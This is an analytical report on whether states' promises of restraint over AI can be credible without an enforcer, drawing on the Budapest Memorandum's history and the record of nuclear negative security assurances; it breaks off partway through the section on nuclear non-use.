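# Can international AI restraint commitments be credible without enforcement?

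## What an unenforced promise between states is

States often promise each other restraint, such as not building a weapon, not testing it, not using it first, or not sending troops across a border. Inside a country, a court can order people to keep their contracts and seize their property if they refuse. No court or police force has that power over states, so a government that promises restraint can usually still break its word.

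A restraint commitment is a state's promise not to build, deploy or use something that it could build, deploy or use. Governments have begun to make such promises about artificial intelligence. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a state has no advanced chips and no prospect of getting any, its promise not to build large AI models is not a restraint commitment, because it could not build them anyway. The US and China's September agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), is not one either, because it is a promise to talk and leaves both countries free to build what they like.

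Enforcement here means that a third party or an agreed procedure can compel a state to comply or punish it for a breach. Retaliation by the parties themselves does not count. If China responded to an American breach by resuming its own programme, it would be protecting its own interests, not enforcing the agreement. The distinction is a little artificial, since fear of retaliation also keeps states to their word. But a strong enough state can retaliate over any promise, while an enforcer exists only if states have created one and given it power over themselves.

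### Assurances and guarantees

Diplomats distinguish a security guarantee, which is a promise to defend another state, by force if necessary, from a security assurance, which is a promise to respect its security with no duty to fight for it. A speaker at a Brookings (2014) event explained that to an American, "guarantee" means a commitment of military force, such as the United States has given Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies. The best-known assurances are in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil.

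The labels "assurance" and "guarantee" are an unreliable guide to what a state has promised. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, points out that President Nixon gave South Vietnam "absolute assurances" of swift and severe retaliation, which amounted to a guarantee. A promise called only an assurance can still create obligations. Brookings' *One more time on avoiding a new Cold War* accepts that the United States had no obligation to send troops to fight for Ukraine, but rejects the conclusion that it had no obligations at all.

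An AI restraint commitment is a kind of assurance. It most closely resembles a negative security assurance, which is a nuclear power's promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. A state protected by a guarantee fears a third country and wonders whether its protector will come to its defense, but under a promise of restraint, the danger comes from the state making the promise.

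### Binding, enforced, believed

It takes one argument to show that a pledge can't be enforced because it isn't legally binding, and another to show that it shouldn't be believed because it can't be enforced, though it is easy to assume both.

Whether a promise between states is binding is a question of law. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explains that states must observe a treaty's terms and are responsible for violations, which can lead to remedies such as reparations and countermeasures. A non-binding agreement has none of these legal consequences. The parties may disagree about which kind they have made. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In the 1990s the United States considered some defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain binding, but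 its partners did not. Lawyers have no universally accepted test for settling such cases. Some ask what the parties intended, and others look to the text, subject and context, whatever the parties say they intended.

Whether a promise can be enforced does not depend on whether it is legally binding. Bradley and colleagues count any agreement not governed by international law as non-binding, even if it has enforcement mechanisms. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is a binding treaty with no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The Iran deal, which the United States considered non-binding, gave inspectors extensive access and exchanged sanctions relief for limits on the nuclear programme. Inspection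 isn't enforcement, but on paper this political deal did much more to support compliance than the treaty did.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold. Patell and Guest add that in game theory, this belief must rest on upholding the commitment being the rational choice when the time comes. In practice, they note, adversaries may believe a promise that fails this test. A government whose safety is at stake should want the stricter standard. This report therefore calls a promise credible if the state receiving it believes it because, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible.

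By that standard, even a sincere promise can lack credibility. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, gives the example of a diner who has just eaten a lot of chocolate cake and resolves to eat none tomorrow. The resolution is sincere and, at that moment, sensible, but the next day the cake looks good again. Governments are in the same position when they promise to forgo something that will tempt them, or their successors, in five years.

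Legal form has some effect on whether states believe a promise. Soldatenko argues that, other things being equal, states attach more weight to a binding promise and find a breach of it harder to excuse, so a state's reluctance to sign a treaty is evidence about its resolve to comply. Hathaway argues in the lecture slides *Nonbinding International Agreements* that breaking a binding agreement may bring reputational costs and reciprocal penalties even where direct legal enforcement is unlikely. These are reasons to prefer a treaty when one is available. But both effects depend on reputation and reciprocity, which also support non-binding promises. This is why Bradley and colleagues find that the two forms often work in much the same way.

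### Most treaties have no enforcer either

An unenforced AI pledge should be compared with actual treaties, most of which have no clause on punishment. Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 treaties registered with the United Nations and found such clauses in only 77 of them, or 33 percent. The share was 46 percent for economic treaties and 44 percent for human rights treaties, but 17 percent for security treaties (8 of 47) and 9 percent for environmental ones. These figures overstate how often an enforcer exists, because Koremenos includes clauses that leave punishment to the members themselves and treaties that merely entitle a state to complain to the UN Security Council. Monitoring provisions are more common, appearing in just over half of the sampled treaties, according to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016).

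States may be punished for breaking a treaty even if it has no punishment clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons, has no such clause, although the temptation to cheat is strong. Koremenos argues that its members deliberately left punishment out to keep their flexibility, and understood that it might follow anyway. Iran's case fits this explanation. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. The agency could not have imposed them itself because, as Wasil and colleagues stress, it can only report what it finds.

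That route is of little use against the states whose AI pledges would count most. The United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto any sanctions against itself. Between them, a binding AI treaty and a non-binding AI pledge would both lack an enforcer unless the parties created a new one. The useful comparison is therefore between promises with stronger and weaker supports, and five supports come up again and again in the record and in the theory:

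- Exact wording lets both sides tell a breach from a permitted act.
- Costs that the promiser has already paid, or would pay for a breach, can reveal its intentions or give it a reason to keep its word.
- Checking, which specialists call verification, gives the other side a chance to discover a breach in time to respond.
- Reputation gives a state something to lose if it will need others to believe its promises later.
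- Reciprocity makes each side's restraint depend on the other's, so that a state that cheats loses the restraint it was enjoying.

### What a state could promise about AI

A pledge of "AI restraint" could mean several different things. The most ambitious kind limits which systems a state may create at all. Such proposals usually cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and inspectors can count the chips that supply it. The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold for regulation, classing general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the loosest allows ten thousand times as much compute as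 the strictest before any restriction applies.

A fixed ceiling also restrains a state less as time passes, even if the state keeps its promise. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year as researchers find more efficient methods. After two years, a model trained right at the ceiling would match one that would have needed nine times the ceiling when the agreement began, using the low estimate, or 3,600 times using the high one. For this reason, Barnett's preferred regime also restricts research that would undermine the ceiling.

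Proposals for a ceiling differ sharply in how they would secure compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine restrictions on research with interviews of researchers, whistleblower programmes, export controls and, if necessary, economic sanctions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which the NATO states and China accept a limit on training compute but cannot halt each other's development. Finke concludes that the main reason to comply would then be to avoid the reputational damage of a violation.

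A state could instead allow training but promise not to deploy certain systems, either by releasing them to the public or by running them itself. The other side would find this much harder to check than a promise not to train. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but that a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Even if the model's owner deleted it, the owner could hardly prove that no copy remained.

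Military pledges rule out particular uses of AI. A state might promise never to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, and several have given such assurances. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep this promise. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find automation attractive.

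The last kind of promise concerns a rival's survival. It rests on the idea of decisive strategic advantage, meaning power so great that a state could impose its will on its rivals and keep that position. Some writers think advanced AI could give a state this advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes hypothetical AI systems that locate all of an enemy's hardened mobile nuclear launchers, which would threaten the enemy's ability to strike back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical, because an AI system that would overwhelm rivals equipped with today's technology might give no such advantage over rivals only slightly behind. The leader would therefore need to gain a large lead quickly. That could happen if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but nobody knows how far that process would go.

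Patell and Guest also doubt that the advantage is attainable, but they think the fear of it is dangerous in itself. A government that expected to lose its independence might attack first. There is some precedent for considering such an attack, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could promise never to use such an advantage to destroy another state, which they call "trampling". This promise leaves the United States free to build the most powerful AI it can. It would be tested only after the United States had become overwhelmingly strong, whereas a state that breaks a training limit does so while its rivals may still be able to respond.

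Companies, not governments, build most advanced AI, which complicates all of these pledges. A state that promises restraint has to answer for firms on its territory, and its rivals may see little difference between the state and those firms. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power.

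### The government that receives the pledge

Suppose a government receives a written pledge from a rival state to train no model above a stated amount of compute and never to use AI to threaten another state's existence. The government has to decide how far to rely on the pledge. It could slow its own AI programme in return, carry on as before while its intelligence services watch the rival's data centres, or dismiss the pledge and prepare to sabotage the data centres.

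A government needs far more trust in its rival to slow down than to refrain from attacking, because slowing down is reckless if the rival is cheating, while attacking might start a nuclear war. Patell and Guest observe that a government may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the rival is on course to get one, and whether the rival would abuse it. The more it doubts these things, the less reassurance it needs to refrain from attacking. The promise also does not have to last forever if the government expects to catch up or find some other protection in the meantime.

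A state that trusts a rival's false promise may discover the breach too late to respond. If it dismisses a promise the rival would have kept, it may pay for an arms race, or start a war, that neither side wanted. Its advisers therefore have to say which precautions it can safely give up based on the text, and for how long.

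## The Budapest Memorandum: what was promised and how it was broken

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, part of its nuclear arsenal was in newly independent Ukraine. Over the next four and a half years, Ukraine sent every warhead to Russia. In return it received reactor fuel, money, debt relief and a set of written promises, which Russia broke in 2014. Russia did keep part of the bargain, although nobody enforced that part either. The history therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one many people draw. Andriy Yermak, as head of the Ukrainian president's office, said "Never again. No more Budapest Memorandums," as quoted by Soldatenko.

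### The arsenal and who controlled it

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, according to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by one of the American negotiators. It had 176 intercontinental missiles, which could carry 1,240 of these warheads, and 44 bombers armed with nuclear cruise missiles. Another 2,500 or so tactical (short-range) warheads had gone to Russia by May 1992.

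Ukraine had custody of the strategic weapons but not full control. Ukrainian troops manned the launch posts and guarded the storage bunkers, as American officials discovered to their surprise in autumn 1993. But both governments said a launch needed orders from Russian headquarters as well as the Ukrainian president, and the Russians had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to launch alone, though they considered Russian warnings about this overstated.

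Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials spent a day with senior missile officers working out what it would take to keep a nuclear force. The warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would expire by the end of the decade. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests. Building new nuclear infrastructure would cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing. The officials also doubted that the weapons would help against the political pressure they expected from Moscow. Pifer suggests that the government kept this review quiet to protect its bargaining position.

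Ukraine had already declared in 1990, four years after the Chornobyl disaster, that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. But many members of its parliament, the Rada, feared Russia and wanted something in exchange for disarming. The United States and Russia both pressed Ukraine to hurry. In April 1993, President Kravchuk complained that the two "together have been twisting my arms painfully", as The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* recounts.

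### Warheads for fuel

A deal between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in September 1993, and the United States began mediating. On 14 January 1994, Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and in the same period Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian observers would watch the Russians dismantle the warheads. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to start the exchange and give Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling its nuclear forces.

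Pifer reports that the presidents put two more terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised that the last warhead would leave by 1 June 1996, a date too sensitive to publish in Ukraine. Yeltsin promised compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads, and kept this promise secret so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same. In February the two countries settled on writing off $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt.

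The last two trains of warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline. A dispute over the debt write-off had threatened the final transfers earlier that month, but Moscow and Kyiv settled it in time. American money and mediation helped, but nobody could compel Russia to ship fuel or Ukraine to ship warheads. Each could see what the other had delivered and could stop its own deliveries.

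### The six undertakings

The security promises had no such schedule. The United States, Britain and Russia made them at a summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. France and China gave separate, shorter statements. In the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), the three powers undertook:

1. to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
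2. not to threaten or use force against its territorial integrity or political independence, and never to use their weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows;
3. not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. to seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it suffered, or was threatened with, aggression involving nuclear weapons;
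5. not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear power;
6. to consult with one another and Ukraine if any question arose about these commitments.

In all but the last of these, the three powers "reaffirm" promises they had made elsewhere. James Timbie, another American negotiator, explains in the Belfer Center's *Ukraine Illuminated* that the United States would not sign a legally binding document on Ukraine's security, so it repeated existing commitments from the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 East-West declaration.

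Ukraine did gain two things. Russia had previously recognised Ukraine's borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, and wanted to repeat that condition. Soldatenko notes that Ukraine got it removed, so Russia acknowledged unconditionally that Crimea was Ukrainian. The duty to consult was also new, and Kyiv valued it because it could bring the Americans and British into a dispute with Moscow.

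The December text also left out a phrase that was useful to Ukraine. In January, the United States and Russia had said they would recognise that borders can change "only by peaceful and consensual means". The Helsinki Final Act, which the December text cites, does contain the same principle.

### Assurances or guarantees

American officials insisted on the English word "assurances" because they were not prepared to make a military commitment to Ukraine and did not expect the Senate to ratify one. Western governments had also refused to make such commitments to Poland and Hungary. A diplomat explained at the time in WISE International's *NPT and East Europe* that granting one to Ukraine would have made it look as if nuclear blackmail had worked.

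The Ukrainian and Russian texts, which have equal authority, nevertheless use the word for "guarantees". Anticipating the problem, the Americans had read a statement into the negotiating record in January 1994 that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian versions of the Trilateral Statement meant "assurance" in the English sense, and the other two delegations agreed. Pifer describes the discrepancy as a translation difficulty, since both English words become "guarantee" in Ukrainian and Russian. Soldatenko is unconvinced. Both languages have closer equivalents for "assurance", and the Rada had made joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty conditional on "security guarantees" in an "international legal document". It probably would not have accepted anything that sounded weaker.

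The memorandum's legal status was also unclear. The Ukrainian version "enters into force" on signature, which is treaty language, while the English and Russian versions "become applicable". Ukraine published the memorandum among its treaties and registered it with the United Nations in 2014, but the United States has called it a political commitment. Soldatenko argues that the negotiators deliberately left the matter open because no clear answer would have satisfied both the Rada and Washington. American negotiators also promised orally that the United States would respond if Russia violated the memorandum, but there is no public record of what response they had in mind. The ambiguity made the agreement possible, but it left Ukraine without an agreed answer on what it cared about most, which was how the United States would respond to a violation.

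### The record from 2003 to 2022

The first serious test came in 2003, when Russia began building a causeway towards Tuzla, a Ukrainian island in the strait between Crimea and Russia. According to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum then, or in 2013 when Russia restricted trade to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. But Soldatenko cites Oleksandr Chalyi, a former senior Ukrainian diplomat, who says that Ukraine did invoke the duty to consult over Tuzla and that informal talks with Russian and American diplomats helped end the crisis. Both accounts could be right if Ukraine raised the memorandum privately but never made a formal request.

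In December 2009, as the START I arms-reduction treaty was expiring, the United States and Russia jointly confirmed that the assurances still stood. In 2013 Belarus, which held a memorandum nearly identical to Ukraine's, complained that American sanctions amounted to economic coercion. Less than a year before Russia seized Crimea, the US embassy publicly replied that the sanctions targeted human rights abuses and other illicit acts by the Belarusian government, and that the memorandum was "not legally binding".

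Russian troops seized airports and other strategic sites in Crimea in February 2014. Moscow at first denied that they were its soldiers. It held a referendum under occupation on 16 March and annexed the peninsula within days. Ukraine asked for the consultations it had been keen to include in the memorandum, and Russia refused to attend (Cruise, 2026, *The Budapest Memorandum*). Ukraine asked again in November 2018, after the Russian coast guard fired on and captured three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. On 19 February 2022, President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had tried three times to convene the signatories without success and would now try a fourth and last time. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later.

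### Russia's justifications

Russian leaders have given several reasons why none of this broke the memorandum. In March 2014, President Putin described the overthrow of Ukraine's government as a revolution that had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. But the promise was to Ukraine, and even a violent change of government does not ordinarily release other states from their commitments to a country.

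In 2016 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, claimed that the memorandum contained a single obligation, not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. It contains six, and the promises to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force come before that one. Литвин (2025) reports in *РФ дотримується Будапештського меморандуму — Лавров* that Lavrov still maintained in October 2025 that Russia complied and that Ukraine was the violator.

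Moscow has also said that it never undertook to force part of Ukraine's population to stay in Ukraine. That is true but irrelevant, because Russia did undertake not to use force, and its soldiers controlled Crimea before anyone voted. The phrase about "consensual" border changes would have made Moscow's argument even harder to defend. Russia also accuses the United States of breaking the memorandum first by instigating the 2014 uprising. Even if it had, that would not cancel Russia's separate promise to Ukraine, and the signatories had agreed to consult over such questions.

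Putin's appeal to self-defence in February 2022 is the only one of these arguments with any basis in the memorandum's text, which allows self-defence as an exception to the promise not to use force. But Ukraine had not attacked Russia. Putin relied partly on requests for help from two separatist "republics" on Ukrainian territory, which Russia had recognised three days earlier despite its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. An exception for self-defence is hard to leave out of any military pledge, but it lets the state that made the pledge judge first whether the exception applies.

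### What the breach cost Russia, and what the others did

The memorandum set no penalty, but Russia faced substantial consequences. The other members of the G8 suspended it in March 2014, and Western governments imposed sanctions that they greatly extended in 2022, when they also froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves. The UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11 in 2014 to uphold Ukraine's territorial integrity and 141 to 5 in 2022 to condemn the invasion. Finland and Sweden, both long outside military alliances, joined NATO. In September 2026, President Trump signed a law allowing still wider sanctions, according to ABC News' *Zelenskyy thanks Trump for signing 'critically important' Russia sanctions bill* (2026).

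It is difficult to say how far these penalties were a response to the broken memorandum in particular. Invading a neighbour violates the UN Charter, and governments would probably have punished Russia even without the memorandum. At most, the broken promise strengthened their case. Soldatenko points out that Ukraine's supporters have used it to rally opposition to Russia and to argue for arming Ukraine. The penalties did not reverse the seizure of Crimea or deter the larger invasion eight years later.

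The United States and Britain gave Ukraine money, training and eventually large quantities of weapons, but ruled out fighting Russia themselves. Help came slowly at first, and Washington did not approve the sale of anti-tank missiles until late 2017. None of this breached the letter of the memorandum, which obliged them to consult and, if nuclear weapons were involved, to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. But expectations went further than the text. According to NV's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026), Clinton wrote on the anniversary in December 2026 that Ukraine had kept its side and had every right to expect the others to honour theirs.

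An American opinion piece, South Seattle Emerald's *Weekend Reads* (2025), argues that the United States has violated the memorandum too, because President Trump sided with Russia over Ukraine's borders and pressed Ukraine to sign over rights to its minerals. The complaint about borders is weak if it rests on diplomatic support alone. The complaint about minerals is harder to dismiss, because the memorandum rules out economic coercion without defining it. Belarus cited the same commitment against American sanctions, and Ukraine could have cited it against Russian trade restrictions.

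### Why the promise failed

The memorandum's failure is usually explained by the fact that nobody could enforce it. In *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, Hoffman supports this explanation by comparing the three countries that received the same assurances. Russia invaded Ukraine. Belarus let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory and has hosted Russian nuclear weapons since 2023. Kazakhstan kept its commitments and was left in peace, but its security still depends on Russian restraint. Hoffman counts all three as failures and concludes that assurances without enforcement are useless for persuading states to disarm.

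But Russia has not attacked Kazakhstan, which received the same assurances and also had no enforcer. The lack of an enforcer therefore cannot explain why Russia attacked Ukraine in particular. It also cannot explain why Russia waited twenty years, because the assurances had lacked an enforcer from the start in 1994. It does explain why nothing in the arrangement could stop Russia once it had decided to attack.

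Others blame the memorandum's vague duties. That is a fair criticism of what the United States and Britain owed Ukraine, since, as Responsible Statecraft observes, the memorandum committed no signatory to any specific punishment of an aggressor. But Russia's promise to respect existing borders was clear. Vagueness could have contributed to the breach only indirectly, if the text led Moscow to expect a weak response.

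A better explanation is the order of the exchange. Ukraine made an irreversible concession in return for a promise Russia could go back on at any time. Yeltsin said at the signing that disarmament "should be irreversible", according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. Until May 1996, Ukraine could hold back warheads if Russia failed to deliver. After that it had none left to hold back, but the promises about borders and force were supposed to last indefinitely. This accounts for why Russia honoured the fuel deal but not the security promises, though it doesn't explain why Russia wanted to break them.

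Changes in Russia itself help explain why it broke the memorandum. Russia had undergone both a power shift, which is a change in relative strength that makes breaking an earlier promise more attractive, and a type shift, which is a change in what a state's leaders want. In 1994 Yeltsin's government was poor, dependent on Western goodwill and about to start a disastrous war in Chechnya. By 2014 Putin had a richer state and a rebuilt army, and a revolution had just removed a Ukrainian president who leaned towards Moscow. Such changes are easy to find in hindsight, but this explanation is more persuasive because some people saw the danger beforehand. In 1993 the Russian parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted disputes over Crimea and argued that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons.

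A ratified treaty did not protect Ukraine's borders either. In the Treaty on Friendship, Cooperation and Partnership, signed in May 1997 and ratified by both parliaments, Russia and Ukraine undertook to respect each other's territorial integrity, confirmed that their existing borders were inviolable, and renounced force against each other. The treaty took effect in 1999 and was still in force when Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine let it lapse in 2019.

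Russia made much the same promise to Ukraine twice, once in the Budapest Memorandum, whose legal status is disputed, and once in a treaty that was clearly binding. It broke both in the same operation. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as diplomacy offers, and it shows that a binding text was not enough to restrain Russia. It cannot settle whether an enforcer would have made the difference, because the treaty had none either. Nor does it show that legal form never matters, since a treaty might still sway a less determined government.

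The most plausible account combines these explanations. Russia's aims had changed and it had grown stronger, which gave it a reason to break its word, and Ukraine had already given up its nuclear weapons, the one thing it could have withheld. With no one to enforce the memorandum, Ukraine then depended on whatever other states chose to do.

### The case that it succeeded

The bargain achieved what Washington wanted in 1994. It removed the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, left Russia as the only nuclear power among the former Soviet states when there could have been four, and allowed START I to take effect. Ukraine's example also helped secure the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Ukraine became one of the largest recipients of American aid and escaped the isolation it would have faced as a new nuclear state.

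Defenders of the deal add that Ukraine did not give up a working deterrent. It could not launch the missiles on its own authority, and the facilities for maintaining the warheads were in Russia. This is convincing for 1994, but Ukraine might have been able to build a deterrent later. It had a factory that made long-range missiles, and Pifer accepts that it had the expertise to maintain a missile force. The obstacles were money, time and the hostility of Washington and Moscow. Nobody knows whether Ukraine would have survived the attempt as an independent state.

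Accounts also differ on whether Ukraine knew what it was accepting. Pifer has argued more recently that neither Americans nor Ukrainians foresaw what Russia would do, and that Kyiv would otherwise have sought firmer guarantees. An article in Lawfare disputes this. Kyiv did ask for a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, and American officials refused. Ukraine's leaders may well have doubted the promise and signed because they had no better offer.

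### What Ukrainians want now

Ukrainian opinion on nuclear weapons has reversed. About 30 percent of Ukrainians wanted to keep them in mid-1994, and 73 percent supported restoring them in December 2024, according to polls cited by Hoffman. The two polls are not fully comparable, because keeping an existing arsenal is different from building a new one and the later poll took place during a war. In another poll, from November 2024, similar shares chose nuclear weapons (31.3 percent) and gradual accession to NATO (29.3 percent) as the best guarantee of Ukraine's security.

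In November 2026, the American envoy Jared Kushner said that Moscow had agreed to guarantees for Ukraine modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The US Congress and Russia would both have to approve the guarantees, and Trump would have to conclude that they were unlikely ever to be used, according to h.ua's *США запропонували складний процес затвердження гарантій безпеки для України* (2026). Russia could therefore block the guarantees meant to protect Ukraine against it. Zoria (2026) wrote in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* that Kyiv had yet to see any commitment in writing.

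Zelenskyy appears to be demanding what Ukraine failed to get in 1994. Euronews' *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee* (2026) reports that he wants the United States and Europe to specify how they would respond to a new attack. He also wants binding written agreements that last for decades, according to Enikos' *Ζελένσκι* (2026). He says that without NATO membership, Ukraine will have to keep an army of a million, which it can hardly afford.

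## Negative security assurances: what a record of non-use proves

Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, but it has kept its promise, made in the same memorandum, not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have made similar promises to most of the world's other states. None has broken these promises by using a nuclear weapon, although no enforcer could have stopped them. This looks like the best evidence that unenforced restraint can last, but only if the promises helped cause the restraint.

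### From a promise of help to a promise of restraint

In June 1968, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to open for signature, states that were going to renounce nuclear weapons wanted protection from those that would keep them. They first received a positive security assurance, a promise of help after a nuclear attack or threat. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 255 (1968)* recognised that if anyone attacked or threatened such a state with nuclear weapons, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, "would have to act immediately". Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. Nobody promised not to carry out such an attack, and a permanent member that carried one out could have vetoed help for its victim. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and both later built nuclear weapons.

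Negative assurances followed in 1978, around a UN special session on disarmament. Export Law Blog's *Security Assurances* reproduces the declarations, and their exceptions match the wars each power was preparing for. The Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them and had none on their territory. This excluded West Germany, where the United States kept warheads. The United States and Britain made an exception if a state allied or associated with a nuclear power attacked them or their allies, so the Soviet Union's allies would lose protection if they joined in a war. France offered assurances only to nuclear-free zones, on terms still to be negotiated, and widened the offer in 1982. China attached no conditions.

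The five powers issued new declarations on 5 and 6 April 1995, less than two weeks before a conference to decide whether to extend the treaty. France described the American, Russian, British and French versions as "practically identical". Each of these four powers said it would not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member of the treaty unless that state attacked it, its troops, its allies or a state it was committed to defend, "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State". Britain added that its assurance would not apply to a state in material breach of the treaty, and the United States made a similar point about compliance.

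Five days later, in Resolution 984, the UN Security Council took note of these statements "with appreciation", which did not turn them into obligations. In 1990, Egypt had asked for an unconditional promise in a legally binding instrument, mandatory action by the Council, sanctions on any attacker and a duty to compensate the victim. That would have amounted to enforcement, at least on paper. On compensation, the Council said only that it intended to recommend "appropriate procedures".

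The 1995 declarations are arguably binding anyway, because in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But states without nuclear weapons have kept asking for a treaty, so they evidently do not want to rely on that argument.

### What the five powers promise now

Most of the current wording is in policy papers and speeches, which a government can replace without asking anyone.

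| State and statement | Does it rule out threats too? | States covered | Exceptions and reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2019 and 2025 white papers | Yes | All states without nuclear weapons, and nuclear-weapon-free zones | None |
| United States, 2018 and 2022 posture reviews | Yes | Treaty members that comply with their non-proliferation obligations | The 2018 review reserved a right to adjust the promise as non-nuclear strategic threats developed |
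| Britain, 2021 Integrated Review | Yes | Treaty members not in material breach | Britain may review the promise if chemical or biological weapons, or emerging technologies of comparable impact, make this necessary |
| France, 2015 presidential speech | No | Treaty members that respect their obligations on weapons of mass destruction | None in the speech |
| Russia, 1995 declaration | No | Treaty members | An attack carried out in association or alliance with a nuclear power |

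The United States and Britain strengthened their promises in 2010 by ruling out threats and dropping the exception for attacks alongside a nuclear power. But they kept the condition about compliance, and each still judges compliance itself. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in 2025. The United States could therefore say that its assurance no longer covered Iran. The United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026 with conventional weapons, which none of these assurances restricts.

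### No first use and the treaty zones

China's promise is older and broader than the others. On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, it declared that it would never "at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. A no-first-use pledge protects nuclear powers until they use a nuclear weapon, and it protects states without nuclear weapons because they can never strike first with one. China has repeated the pledge since, and in 1995 it called for a treaty binding all the nuclear powers to it. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, and Russia abandoned it in 1993.

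Nuclear-weapon-free zones offer a legally binding alternative. The states of a region agree by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out, and the nuclear powers can sign a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. All five have ratified the protocol for Latin America and the Caribbean. Russia, China, Britain and France have also ratified the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. The United States has signed these three but not ratified them, and in 2026 the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, was still urging it to do so. As of 2025, none of the five had signed the protocol for Southeast Asia, although China had long said it was willing. One reason is that the zone includes large areas of sea.

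Ratification did not remove the exceptions. When Britain ratified the Latin American protocol, it declared itself free to reconsider its commitment if a member of the zone committed aggression with a nuclear power's support. After the United States signed the African protocol in 1996, White House official Robert Bell said the protocol would not limit American options if a member of the zone attacked with weapons of mass destruction. A state in one of these zones may therefore have a binding promise that is narrower than China's political one.

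### The record on use and the record on threats

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nuclear powers have fought long wars against states without nuclear weapons, and lost some of them. The United States withdrew from Vietnam and the Soviet Union from Afghanistan without using a nuclear weapon.

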